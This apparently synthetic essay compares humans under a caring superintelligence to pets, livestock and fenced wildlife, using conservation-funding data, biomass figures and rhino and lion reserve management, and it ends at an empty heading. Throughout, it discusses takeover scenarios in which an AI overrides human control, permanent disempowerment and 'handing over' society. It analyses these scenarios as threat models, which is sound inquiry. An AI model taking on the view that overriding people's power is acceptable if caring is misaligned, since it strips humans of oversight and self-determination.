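# Wildlife Conservation and Pet-Keeping as Analogies for Human Life under a Caring Superintelligence

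## How animals became a model for humans under superintelligent AI

Most people who keep or protect animals want them to do well, but they also control them. Reserve managers fence rhinos in and saw off their horns to deter poachers. Zoos breed endangered species in captivity and decide which animals will mate. Pet owners neuter their dogs, choose their food and lock the door at night, and over many generations breeders have changed the bodies and temperaments of whole species. For more than fifty years, people who discuss artificial intelligence (AI) have used these relationships to picture how humans might live alongside machines far more capable than themselves.

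In comparisons of humans to animals, the AI is usually a superintelligence, meaning one far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Much of the writing about superintelligence concerns the danger that it would kill people or ignore them. The animal comparison is about another outcome, in which humans survive and a superintelligence looks after them, perhaps very well, but can override any power they hold. It provides their food, medicine and safety, and sets the limits on what they may do.

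A keeper holds lasting power over a weaker being and looks after it. Pet owners, zoos and reserve managers are keepers, and so is the AI in this scenario. When a keeper sincerely wants the weaker being, or its species, to do well, the keeper's restrictions are a form of caring control.

### Pets, dogs and gorillas

The best-known version of the comparison is attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), a Life magazine article about a Stanford robot, quotes him as saying, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky was discussing a computer that ran the economy or the nuclear defences and came to put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. He said people could not just unplug it, because that would be like cutting off the country's food supply. Humans would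 then survive only as long as the computers allowed it. Darrach's next paragraph calls this a catastrophe, so Minsky was describing life as pets as a lucky outcome within a disaster.

Minsky may never have said the line about pets. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, gathered several reasons to distrust Darrach's article. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations in it, and he later called its most famous forecast (a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years) "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, complained that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. It is unclear whether the rebuttal covered the line about pets, and Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy. It is safest to credit the line to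 the article rather than to Minsky.

The comparison to dogs comes from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. When Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, asked him whether he could imagine being friends with a robot, Shannon said he could, very easily. He then imagined a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Earlier in the conversation, while discussing chess computers, he had said that he was rooting for the machines. The two remarks have since been merged, perhaps because Omni magazine ran the interview in a slightly different form. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* printed them as a single sentence in August 2026. The headline presented the quote as a warning, but the article presented it as a picture of companionship and mutual respect.

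In 2015, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak used the comparison with pets first as a warning and then as a reassurance. At a trade show in Chicago he warned that people could become the "family pet to the machines", as DC Velocity (2015) reported. By June he had changed his mind, telling a conference in Austin that the idea of machines in charge used to scare him and now comforted him, according to Fortune (2015). According to The Independent's *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak*, he expected robots to keep humans around as part of nature. According to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, he expected them to realise that they need humans. He joked that he had started feeding his dog steak and chicken every night, on the principle of doing unto others.

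Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was using the same image by 2015. He recently repeated his view that humans will be "like pet Labradors" after superintelligence (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

Two academics compared humans to gorillas instead of pets. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, developed the comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the human lineage, and things have not gone well for gorillas since. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much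 more intelligent machines. Critics reply that, among other differences, gorillas did not design humans. But the comparison shows more clearly than the pet remarks that the outcome depends on who holds power, whatever anyone feels about gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, and many people like them, yet human decisions about farming, mining and hunting determine whether they survive.

### The comparison in 2026

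In *Will You Be AI's Pet?* (2026), a public lecture at Gresham College in London, the Swansea University computer scientist Matt Jones began with his own two dogs. They eat well, see a vet and do no work, while their wolf ancestors hunted and took risks. In Jones's account, wolves became dogs without force, as some lingered near human campfires for warmth and scraps and a new relationship formed over generations. He asked his audience where the campfires of AI are, and who is choosing to sit beside them.

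Jones also pointed out that animals in human care lead different lives. The dog is given everything and loses the habit of providing for itself. The cat accepts food but can leave through the flap. The reptile makes choices inside an enclosure that someone else designed. The bird is safe in a cage too small for its abilities, and the fish stays healthy only as long as nothing goes wrong with the tank. Jones was mostly describing products already on sale, such as sensors that track an elderly parent's movements and detect falls, and he regards talk of a superintelligent takeover as a distraction from nearer harms. His lecture is therefore weak evidence about superintelligence, but it does show that a person can come under a keeper's care by accepting one convenience after another.

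In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a big AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying, which was his greatest fear. Teslo calls the wider attitude "handoverism". Under it, people become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to it.

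One unnamed employee's account and the impressions of a writer who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks cannot establish how common the attitude is. Mills reported similar views for the news site Axios on 25 November. People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the view extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but added that not everyone who holds it welcomes the prospect.

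The argument for handing control to AI starts with self-driving cars. Once software has a better safety record than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same logic, once an AI cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control is irrational or even unethical. Mills cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but also that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. Rival executives objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

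Amodei responded in a post the same day. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026), he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between an AI that governs society and an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that he had not addressed his previous remarks.

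Amodei's and Altman's stated positions are close, since Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". The remaining dispute is over how much people can delegate to AI before they have handed over that future. The animal comparison is relevant because a keeper's power consists largely of tasks, such as choosing the food, booking the vet and locking the gate. If an AI did enough of the equivalent tasks for humans, and nobody could take them back, it would be a keeper even if nobody had voted to make it one.

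### Comfort, warning and complaint

People have compared humans under AI to animals both to reassure and to warn. In June 2015, Wozniak offered the comparison as comfort, reasoning that machines may treat people kindly because people treat their dogs kindly. The gorilla comparison is a warning, as is *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, published by the American animal rights group Rise for Animals in October 2026. It discusses a scenario from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which AI consumes the resources people need without hating anyone, much as people wipe out ants in a kitchen. The group adds that AI learns from human writing, which often treats lower intelligence as a licence to exploit, and it fears a future in which machines farm people. It also argues that if people dread this treatment, they should stop giving it to animals.

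Others object to being a pet at all, however good the life. This is the main objection in Teslo's essay. Mills quotes a religious version from Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, who said that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". Some political philosophers make a secular version, arguing that a kind owner's pet is still unfree because the owner could always stop being kind.

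Comfort and warning are predictions about how humans would be treated, so data on how long zoo animals live or how many dogs end up in shelters can strengthen or weaken them. The complaint about status is a judgement about what matters, so even proof that every pet dog is healthy and content would not refute it.

### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts with a known case and an unknown one. It lists features that the two share, notes that the known case also has some further property, and concludes that the unknown case probably has it too. In letters:

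- The known case has features A, B and C, and also has property X.
- The unknown case has features A, B and C.
- So the unknown case probably has X.

Medicine relies on arguments from analogy. If a drug damages the livers of rats, doctors worry about human livers, because rats and humans break down many drugs by similar chemical routes. Shared features that don't help to bring about the effect being inferred, such as having ears, add little or no support.

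Wozniak's version fits the pattern, with the dog and its owner as the known case and the human and the superintelligence as the unknown one. In both, one side is much cleverer, holds the power and supplies what the other depends on. Wozniak infers that humans will be treated well because the dog gets steak. But dogs do well because people are fond of them, after thousands of years of living together and of breeding for traits that people like. The gap in intelligence does not explain their treatment, since many researchers consider pigs about as intelligent as dogs, and most pigs that people keep are slaughtered. The conclusion does not carry over unless something gives a superintelligence a comparable fondness for humans.

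An analogy can also fail because the unknown case has a feature that would block the result. Humans can talk to an AI, write down terms and shape its training, which dogs cannot do with their owners. Or the known case may be described wrongly, as when someone cites the happy life of pets and forgets the ones in shelters. Another common fault is choosing the animal to suit the conclusion. Labradors and battery hens are both less intelligent than their keepers, but comparing humans to Labradors gives a cheerful forecast, while comparing them to battery hens gives a horrifying one.

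A single case can still refute a universal claim. For example, one devoted owner who neuters her cat and keeps it indoors disproves the claim that any keeper who truly cared about a weaker being would leave it free. This doesn't require predicting how a superintelligence would behave.

### Whether an AI would care, and what a caring AI would do

These discussions often conflate whether a superintelligence would care about humans with what it would do with its power if it did. Rise for Animals' warning is mostly about whether an AI would care, and the group quotes Soares's view that nobody yet knows how to make one do so. Teslo's lab employee hopes for a benevolent AI and takes for granted what it would do with its power. Wozniak guesses at whether machines will care and assumes that all will be well if they do.

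How people treat animals reveals little about whether an AI would care. Human affection for animals grew out of human evolution, upbringing and culture, and an AI's motives would come from its training. The record is much more informative about what care does once a keeper has power, because millions of people have sincerely looked after animals and have left behind laws, veterinary records and population counts. Suppose, then, that the AI does care. The thing to explain is why a caring keeper would restrict anyone. With animals, keepers have five reasons for control:

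- Scarcity of land, money or homes. A shelter neuters every cat it takes in because it already has more kittens than people willing to adopt them.
- Ignorance of what the animal wants or will do. The new owner of a rescued dog keeps it on the lead for the first few weeks, because she cannot tell whether it would come back when called.
- Danger to others. A man whose dog has bitten a visitor puts a muzzle on it before every walk.
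- Protection of the animal itself. A family beside a busy road keeps its cat indoors, however long the cat sits at the door. Overriding a being's choices for its own good in this way is paternalism.
- The keeper's taste or convenience. An owner shuts the dog in the kitchen when guests arrive because she does not want hair on their clothes.

One restriction can have several of these reasons at once. A dog owner may choose neutering to prevent puppies that nobody will take, to spare the dog certain diseases and to stop it marking the furniture. Owners do not always know which reason matters most to them, and the kindest one is the easiest to give. The actual reason matters because each depends on different circumstances. The shelter would have less reason to neuter if homes were plentiful, and the rescued dog could come off the lead once its owner understood it, but neither change would let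 the other dog out of the kitchen.

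## Which animals humans protect, and why

All five reasons for control assume a keeper who cares about the animal. Most animals in human power have no such keeper. Farmers feed and shelter their cattle, and some are fond of them, but they keep cattle to sell. Wild animals mostly depend on people who are not thinking about them, such as loggers, builders and fishing crews. The pets and gorillas in the AI comparisons are unusually well-liked, and any forecast based on them depends on how people came to choose those animals.

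### Wild animals, livestock and pets by weight

Total weight, or biomass, lets us compare species as different as mice and whales. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, collected population counts for several hundred species and used them to build a model that estimates the biomass of the species nobody has counted. They estimated that the world's wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, or 3 kg for each living person. The table shows this total beside their other estimates. The figures for dogs and cats come from a blog post about the same study, *For every kilogram of wild land mammal there are over 50 kilograms* (2024).

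| Mammals | Total weight (million tonnes) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 | |
| Humans | 390 | |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 | 20 to 80 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 | 13 to 38 |
| Dogs | 20 | |
| Cats | 2 | |

Estimates of the total weight of wild mammals are rough, but even the highest are far below the weight of livestock. Cattle alone account for 38% of the weight of all mammals, while wild mammals on land and at sea account for 5%, according to charts by the research site Our World in Data.

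Livestock outweigh dogs and cats by more than 25 to 1. This ratio overstates the difference in numbers, because one cow weighs as much as dozens of dogs. But the table covers only mammals, so it leaves out chickens and farmed fish, which far outnumber cattle. By any reasonable count, farming is the most common relationship between people and the animals they keep.

Greenspoon and colleagues in the same laboratory later estimated the total weight of mammals since 1850, and the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) summarises the results. The weight of wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while that of domesticated animals grew by 400% and that of humans by 700%. In 1850, African elephants alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do today.

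Domesticated animals multiplied because people had a use for them, though a large population doesn't mean they live well. Being useful did not help whales, which nobody owned or bred. Industrial hunting accounts for much of the fall in the total mass of marine mammals from 130 million tonnes to 40 million, and the great whales have only partly recovered since commercial hunting was banned about 40 years ago.

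### How many species are dying out

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) grades species by their risk of extinction in its Red List. By 2019 it had recorded 873 extinctions since 1500, less than 1% of the roughly 106,000 species it had assessed, according to the World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019). It has since moved 310 species into the extinct category within five years, according to Noticias Ambientales' *Last year 44 species were declared extinct*. Some of these probably died out long before they were listed, because the total jumps whenever specialists finish a large study. In July 2026 the list gained five marsupials, according to Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026).

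The Red List now includes 50,633 threatened species (those graded vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered), up from 40,084 in 2021, according to a Serbian news report, *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje porastao za 10.000 za pet godina* (2026). The IUCN has also been assessing many more species, so the increase does not necessarily mean a sudden collapse. The threatened share of assessed species has hardly changed, from 27% in 2019 to 28% now.

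Falling numbers are a better guide to what has happened to wild animals. *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend* (Price, 2026) reports that populations of thousands of vertebrate species shrank by 73% on average between 1970 and 2022. This figure averages the percentage change in each population, so it does not mean that 73% of all vertebrates have disappeared. Together, the figures suggest that most wild species have so far survived human expansion, but often with far fewer animals and less land.

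### Which species get the money

Conservation has rescued some species. In December 2026 the IUCN moved the sei whale and the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, into lower risk categories. Sei whale numbers have tripled since the 1970s under international protection, and the Arabian oryx, which had once died out in the wild, now has more than 1,200 mature animals (Nitnaware, *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, 2026). The same update included the first worldwide assessment of freshwater mussels and snails, which classed 44% of them as threatened (Tierwelt, *Rote Liste*, 2026).

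Funding follows a similar pattern. Guenard, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, analysed about 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years. Only about 6% of threatened species received any funding, yet 29% of the money went to species of "least concern", the grade for those at little or no risk. The total was small, at $1.93 billion from 37 governments and non-governmental organisations, or about $77 million a year, according to the University of Hong Kong's announcement, *Who Gets the Lion’s Share?* (2025).

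Vertebrates received 83% of the money, plants and invertebrates 6.6% each, and fungi and algae less than 0.2%, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species* (2025). There were favourites among the vertebrates too:

- Amphibians make up a quarter of threatened vertebrate species and received about 2% of the funding.
- Seven species of marine turtle took 87% of the money for reptiles, although more than a thousand lizards and snakes are threatened.
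- Just 47 species absorbed nearly 40% of the money for single-species projects, according to Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many*. More than 500 projects went to popular animals such as grey wolves and brown bears, both of least concern.

The European Union's LIFE fund also favors vertebrates. According to *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030*, it spent about €970 million on vertebrates and €150 million on invertebrates. Europe has about 1,800 known vertebrate species and 130,300 known invertebrate species, so the fund spent roughly €540,000 per vertebrate species and €1,150 per invertebrate species, a ratio of 468 to 1.

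The 6% figure makes human neglect look worse than it is. Guenard and colleagues counted projects aimed at particular species, mostly backed by large funders, and left out much local work and the protection of whole habitats. Using a looser test, *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* reports that 58.7% of threatened species in the best-studied animal groups have at least one conservation measure in place. The other 5,193 species have none, and about two-thirds of them are freshwater fish, amphibians and reptiles.

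### What makes an animal appealing

Size and likeness to humans both seem to help an animal get protection. Andy Green, an outside scientist whom Science Media Centre Spain asked about the funding study, said most of the money goes to primates, elephants and species that resemble pets, such as lions and wolves. Conservation also favours animals closely related to humans or with humanlike features, according to *Conservation of parasites*, and nearly everyone, including conservation managers, dislikes parasites.

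Usefulness may also matter. Green noted that the little money spent on insects goes mainly to bees and butterflies, although dragonflies are particularly threatened. Bees pollinate crops and butterflies are pretty, so it is unclear from this example whether usefulness or beauty attracts the money.

Plain animals can disappear almost unstudied. The Java stingaree, a small ray without markings, was the first marine fish that people are known to have driven extinct. Scientists described it in 1864 and it lived in shallow water, but *Too threatened to try* reports that they studied it very little before it died out. Its appearance was probably only part of the reason, since it lived in a small area of a poor region and researchers tend to avoid the rarest rays.

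These patterns in funding and research are only indirect evidence of what the public likes. Cost must explain some of them, because an elephant needs more land and guards than a frog. But it cannot explain why cheaper animals so often get nothing, or why safe species receive more than a quarter of the money.

### Would an AI preserve humans as they are?

Some people hope that an AI would keep humans around much as humans try to preserve nature. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Nate Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly reply that an AI will probably have strange desires of its own and no humanlike wish to preserve anything. They also argue that even such a wish would not be enough.

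Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people want to preserve the parts of nature that appeal to their other values, rather than nature as such. People campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out largely unnoticed, and many would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Some would also alter the species they kept. Screwworm fly larvae, for example, eat living animals and cause terrible pain. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that most people would insist on leaving the flies as they are if they could easily be re-engineered to numb their hosts or lay their eggs in plants.

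An AI's wish to preserve humans would likewise be mixed with its other values. It might be as repelled by some ordinary human state of mind as people are by the screwworm's habits, and keep a new breed of humans with music or loneliness edited out.

The funding data support the first half of this argument, since they show that human concern for wildlife follows taste. The screwworm is weaker support for the second half. People would change the fly to protect its victims, whereas loneliness harms only the person who feels it. Dogs are a closer match, because breeders have reshaped them largely to suit human tastes. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares describe only a possibility. Many conservationists want wild animals to stay as they are, and an AI could want the same for humans.

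### The case that survival would be cheap

A more hopeful argument appears in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Its author expects humans to lose control of the future for good, but to survive and live well. The argument runs as follows:

1. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract something useful from them.
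2. A technologically mature superintelligence could make anything it wanted without human help, so it would have no such use for humans and no motive to farm them.
3. People let wild species die out when saving them is costly. Someone has to notice the decline, many people have to cooperate, and the animals may do damage.
4. For a superintelligence with an overwhelming advantage, all of this would be easy, and humans would pose no danger. Keeping them alive and well would cost almost nothing.
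5. So even a slight concern for humans would be enough to save them.

The author thinks AI models might have a slight concern for humans because they learn from human writing and may pick up some human values from it. If people discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, they would presumably not let it die out when they could save it safely and with few resources. The author thinks AIs might regard humans similarly.

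In this future, humans would receive only a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach, which would limit how far they could develop and how long their civilisation could last. Within that fraction, the author sees no reason for a superintelligence to provide anything less than the best life possible. It would not have to run people's lives, because it could make avoiding coercion one of its aims.

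The argument works well against the farm analogy. Most of the mammals in the table are treated as they are because farmers need them. The argument removes that motive, and with it a good reason to expect that machines would farm people. But the same motive also keeps cattle fed and numerous. An animal that nobody needs won't be farmed, and it can still lose its land to someone else. The essay therefore depends heavily on its fifth step, as the author accepts in the comments, calling minimal alignment (some small degree of concern for humans) "a necessary premise".

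A superintelligence that preserves humanity may also preserve less than people hope for. The author concedes that a stingy one could let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

### Arnault's $77

A year before that essay, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky had criticized a cruder argument that sparing Earth would take few resources. People who want AI development to go as fast as possible say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System has plenty of room. In response, Yudkowsky imagined an AI building a Dyson sphere, a shell around the Sun that captures all its light, and asked how much energy the AI would lose by leaving a hole for Earth.

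Earth is a disc of radius *r* as seen from the Sun, at a distance *d*, so it intercepts this fraction of the sunlight:

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is less than half a billionth. The luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would never miss it. He could easily spend that much on something he wanted, but whether he did would depend almost entirely on his wanting it and very little on the size of his fortune.

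Humans could not count on buying sunlight from a superintelligence either. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In an example from Yudkowsky, trading hot dogs for buns saves the stronger country one of every 26 hours of work and the weaker country five of every 50. But the rule assumes that both countries continue to exist, so it does not show that trading with a neighbour is always more profitable than taking its land. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but many went to the glue factory because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

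Yudkowsky and the LessWrong essayist both think that a superintelligence with no concern for humans would not spare them, and that one with some concern could easily spare them. Yudkowsky remarks that a caring AI would not need a large Solar System, because a human body runs on about 100 watts and 800 billion watts would be enough for everyone. They disagree about whether AIs will have that concern. Yudkowsky says that nobody can currently instil it, while the essayist thinks that training on human data, or partly successful attempts at alignment, might do so.

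When commenters on the essay brought up Arnault, the author replied that billionaires refuse many requests because they could not afford to grant every similar one, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous thing that would take few resources to save. Another commenter argued that people do spend something on endangered species, and that the same fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humans alive.

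A rough calculation supports that last claim. The $77 million a year that Guenard and colleagues traced was between one and two millionths of the world's economic output, if output averaged about $50 trillion a year over the period. That is about three thousand times the fraction of sunlight that Earth needs, so by this measure humans are already generous enough to leave the hole in the sphere. But the money went to about 6% of threatened species. An AI as generous and as selective as humans could give its favourites far more than Earth's share of sunlight and give people nothing.

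### Reasoning from pets and pandas

Someone who pictures humans as Labradors or pandas is choosing from the animals that people already like. By weight, dogs and cats make up about 3% of all nonhuman mammals. Wild land mammals, of which pandas are a tiny part, make up about another 3%, and marine mammals make up 6%. Almost all the rest is livestock, so a forecast based on the typical mammal in human power would compare humans to cattle.

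That forecast would have its own flaw, because people keep cattle for a purpose that a superintelligence may not have. Apart from farm animals, the closest comparison is with wild animals that people neither need nor fear. People have worked hard to save some of these, such as the Arabian oryx, but hardly any researchers studied others, such as the Java stingaree. Pandas are safe partly because people find them lovable, so a forecast based on them, like Wozniak's forecast from his dog, leaves open whether a superintelligence would feel that way about humans.

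## Reserves, fences and the dehorning of rhinos

A wild animal that people decide to protect often lives in a reserve. It may rarely meet a person there, but managers decide how far it can walk, where it can drink and which other animals it lives with.

### How a fenced reserve runs

allAfrica's *Should Wildlife Parks Be Fenced?* uses satellite images to compare the land inside and outside 60 national parks in 17 African countries. Fully fenced parks differed most from their surroundings, with much more farmland, housing and roads outside than inside. The change was more gradual around unfenced parks, such as Chobe in Botswana. Fences probably explain part of this difference, but governments may also be more likely to fence parks already surrounded by farms.

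*Fencing Africa's protected areas* (Pekor, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of managers and other experts at 63 fenced and 121 unfenced areas. About half of the fenced areas had put up fences mainly to prevent conflict between people and wildlife, such as elephants raiding crops or lions killing cattle. But the benefit respondents mentioned most often was a clear boundary that kept people from moving in. Fences therefore serve two of the five reasons for control, danger to others and protection of the animals. Ignorance strengthens the first, because a manager who cannot tell which elephant will raid a field has to contain them all.

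About two-thirds of the fenced areas had electrified at least 90% of their fence, usually at around 6,000 volts. At 43% of them, buried fencing, rocks or a low electric wire also stopped lions and other animals from digging underneath. Respondents estimated that a new fence would cost a median of $9,522 per kilometre. A circular reserve of 600 km², the median size of the fenced areas, has a perimeter of about 87 km, so its fence would cost roughly $830,000. Proper upkeep would cost another $42,000 a year by the respondents' estimates, but the median maintenance budget would provide only about $15,000.

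Many fences fail to keep animals in. Surveyed managers estimated that leopards escaped about 12 times a month from the average fenced area, and warthogs and other digging animals about 11 times. Rhinos escaped about once in three years. Lions escaped seven times a month where nothing stopped them from digging, and about once a year where a barrier did. These figures are guesses and vary widely between reserves.

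An animal that gets out of a reserve may destroy crops, kill livestock or damage property, as happens around South Africa's Kruger National Park. Farmers sometimes kill such animals in retaliation. Managers can capture the animal and release it elsewhere, which *Genetic guidelines for translocations* classes as a non-lethal form of control.

Other staff watch for people coming in. Greater Kruger is a group of reserves, including the national park, with fences around the outside but free movement for animals within. *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching* (Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how 11 of these reserves tried to stop poachers between 2017 and 2023. They had more than 500 anti-poaching rangers in the field at any time, 47 tracking dogs and 671 cameras, and staff checked 1,150 km of roads and riverbeds for footprints. Because insiders tell criminal gangs about patrols,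 the reserves also ran 5,562 lie-detector tests and dismissed 129 people who failed one. From 2017 to 2021, rhino protection cost about $3,120 per rhino per year.

A fence can cut animals off from rivers, so managers often provide water. One South African reserve has troughs, earth dams and concrete pans. *Insights into artificial waterhole utilization patterns by elephants and rhinos* reports that white rhino cows there visited only the earth dams. The study included few white rhinos, but it suggests that the type of waterhole a manager provides can affect which animals use it.

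White rhinos also tended to avoid land inside the fence that was near the fence line or camps, according to *Resource availability and human activity shape the landscape distribution of white rhinoceros*. They avoided the rangers' small camps more than the large tourist camps, and the researchers suspect the ranger camps are noisier. If so, the people guarding the rhinos also make some of the land less usable for them.

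### Moving lions between reserves

Young male lions normally leave home and breed elsewhere, but a fence stops them, so managers have to move lions between reserves. Lions had disappeared from most of South Africa by the early 1900s, and small fenced reserves began bringing them back in the early 1990s. *Fenced and Fragmented* (Miller, Harper and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 700 lions lived in 44 reserves by 2011. By one estimate, a viable lion population needs at least 50 prides, far more than any of these reserves can hold. The paper therefore recommends treating the lions in all the reserves as one population, a "managed metapopulation", in which transfers replace natural movement. Managers moved about 800 lions between small reserves from 1990 to 2013, according to *Assessing the Social Cohesion of a Translocated Pride of White Lions*.

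Managers had paid little attention to genetics when they chose lions for the reserves, and had mixed animals from four distinct populations. Miller and colleagues analysed DNA from 351 lions and found that each small reserve had less genetic variety than Kruger, but that together the reserves had nearly as much. Inbreeding was low in every reserve they tested except Marakele, where the lions in the sample may have been close relatives.

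The researchers also showed how a DNA test could guide a transfer. Managers had moved two males to a new reserve and wanted to send them two females from the same original reserve, so the researchers first measured how closely the females were related to the males. In effect, managers were choosing the lions' mates. They intervene because the areas left for lions are small and often have farms between them.

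### The dispute over fencing lions

In 2013, the lion researcher Craig Packer and his colleagues argued in *Ecology Letters* that fencing was the best way to conserve African lions. They compared lion densities in fenced and unfenced areas with each area's carrying capacity, the number of animals the land can support over time, and projected the populations forward. They concluded that every fenced population would stay close to its carrying capacity for a century, but that fewer than half of the unfenced populations were likely to stay above 10% of theirs for the next 20 to 40 years.

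Creel, Becker and colleagues (2013), in *Conserving large populations of lions*, used the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that Packer's team had measured density when the number of lions mattered more. In 10 of the 17 fenced reserves, 10% of carrying capacity meant five lions or fewer. By this standard, 29 lions across ten reserves would count as ten successes, while 640 lions in Tanzania's Selous Game Reserve would count as a failure.

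The fenced areas also differed from the unfenced ones in ways that could explain their lion densities:

| | Fenced areas | Unfenced areas |
|---|---|---|
| Median spending per km² | $1,900 | $251 |
| Median size | 399 km² | 4,471 km² |
| Share that received lions from elsewhere during the study period | 56% | 0% |

When Creel and colleagues left out the lion populations above carrying capacity and controlled for spending, they could no longer detect any effect of fencing on lion density. They also calculated that unfenced areas conserved many more lions per dollar.

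That last result does not prove that unfenced lions are safer. A large area with a small budget can hold many lions and still be losing them, which worried Packer's team. Neither side had an experiment comparing reserves that differed only in whether they were fenced, and some of the lion counts were rough. Two years later, a paper led by Sarah Durant, one of Creel's co-authors, described scientific understanding of fences as "still in its infancy", according to Mongabay's *On the fence about wildlife fencing* (2015).

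The two teams also partly disagreed about what to save. Packer's measure favours land full of lions, while Creel's favours a large total, and neither shows how well individual lions live. A keeper could sincerely care about a species and still overlook the welfare of its individual members.

### What fences cost the animals

One drawback of fencing is crowding. In fenced reserves smaller than 1,000 km², lion density averaged 154% of the estimated carrying capacity, and in two reserves it was above 290%. Confinement can disrupt lions' territories, isolate them genetically and make them less resistant to disease, according to *Considerations on effort, precision and accuracy for long‐term monitoring of African lions*. Their prey suffers too, because it has less room to avoid them. Managers then have to remove some of the lions, sometimes by killing them.

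Fences can also disrupt migration or the movement of animals to new territory. Respondents reported this at 60% of the fenced areas in Pekor and colleagues' survey. Elephants were affected at a third of the areas, and buffalo and wildebeest at 13% each. Earlier research has linked fences to mass deaths of hoofed animals that could not leave when food or water ran short.

The 60% is the share of areas where someone reported a problem, so it does not measure how far the animals would otherwise have travelled. Several respondents said their fence made little difference because people had already made the land outside unlivable for wildlife. Some managers try to reduce the harm, and about a third of the fences had deliberate gaps, mainly to let elephants or people through.

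Fences can even help poachers. At 37% of the fenced areas with communities nearby, respondents had seen evidence of snares made from fence wire.

### The idea of a human reserve

People discussing AI risk online sometimes use the phrase "human reserve" for a future in which AI lets humanity survive in a protected place of its own. One argument for expecting this is that many kinds of AI might learn a general rule against irreversible actions that destroy complex, finely tuned systems. Human society is such a system, so an AI might preserve it out of caution even if it had no fondness for people, much as an engineer might leave alone an old machine that nobody fully understands.

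This rule would protect the system, but not necessarily the people in it. Lion managers can keep a population healthy while sending a particular lion to an unfamiliar reserve, and an AI could keep humanity going while treating many people badly. The rule favours leaving things alone, but wildlife managers find that hard on small pieces of land. None of the unfenced areas in the lion dispute received lions from elsewhere, while more than half of the much smaller fenced ones did. If the comparison holds, humans with plenty of room would need less management than humans in a small enclave.

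### How vets dehorn a rhino

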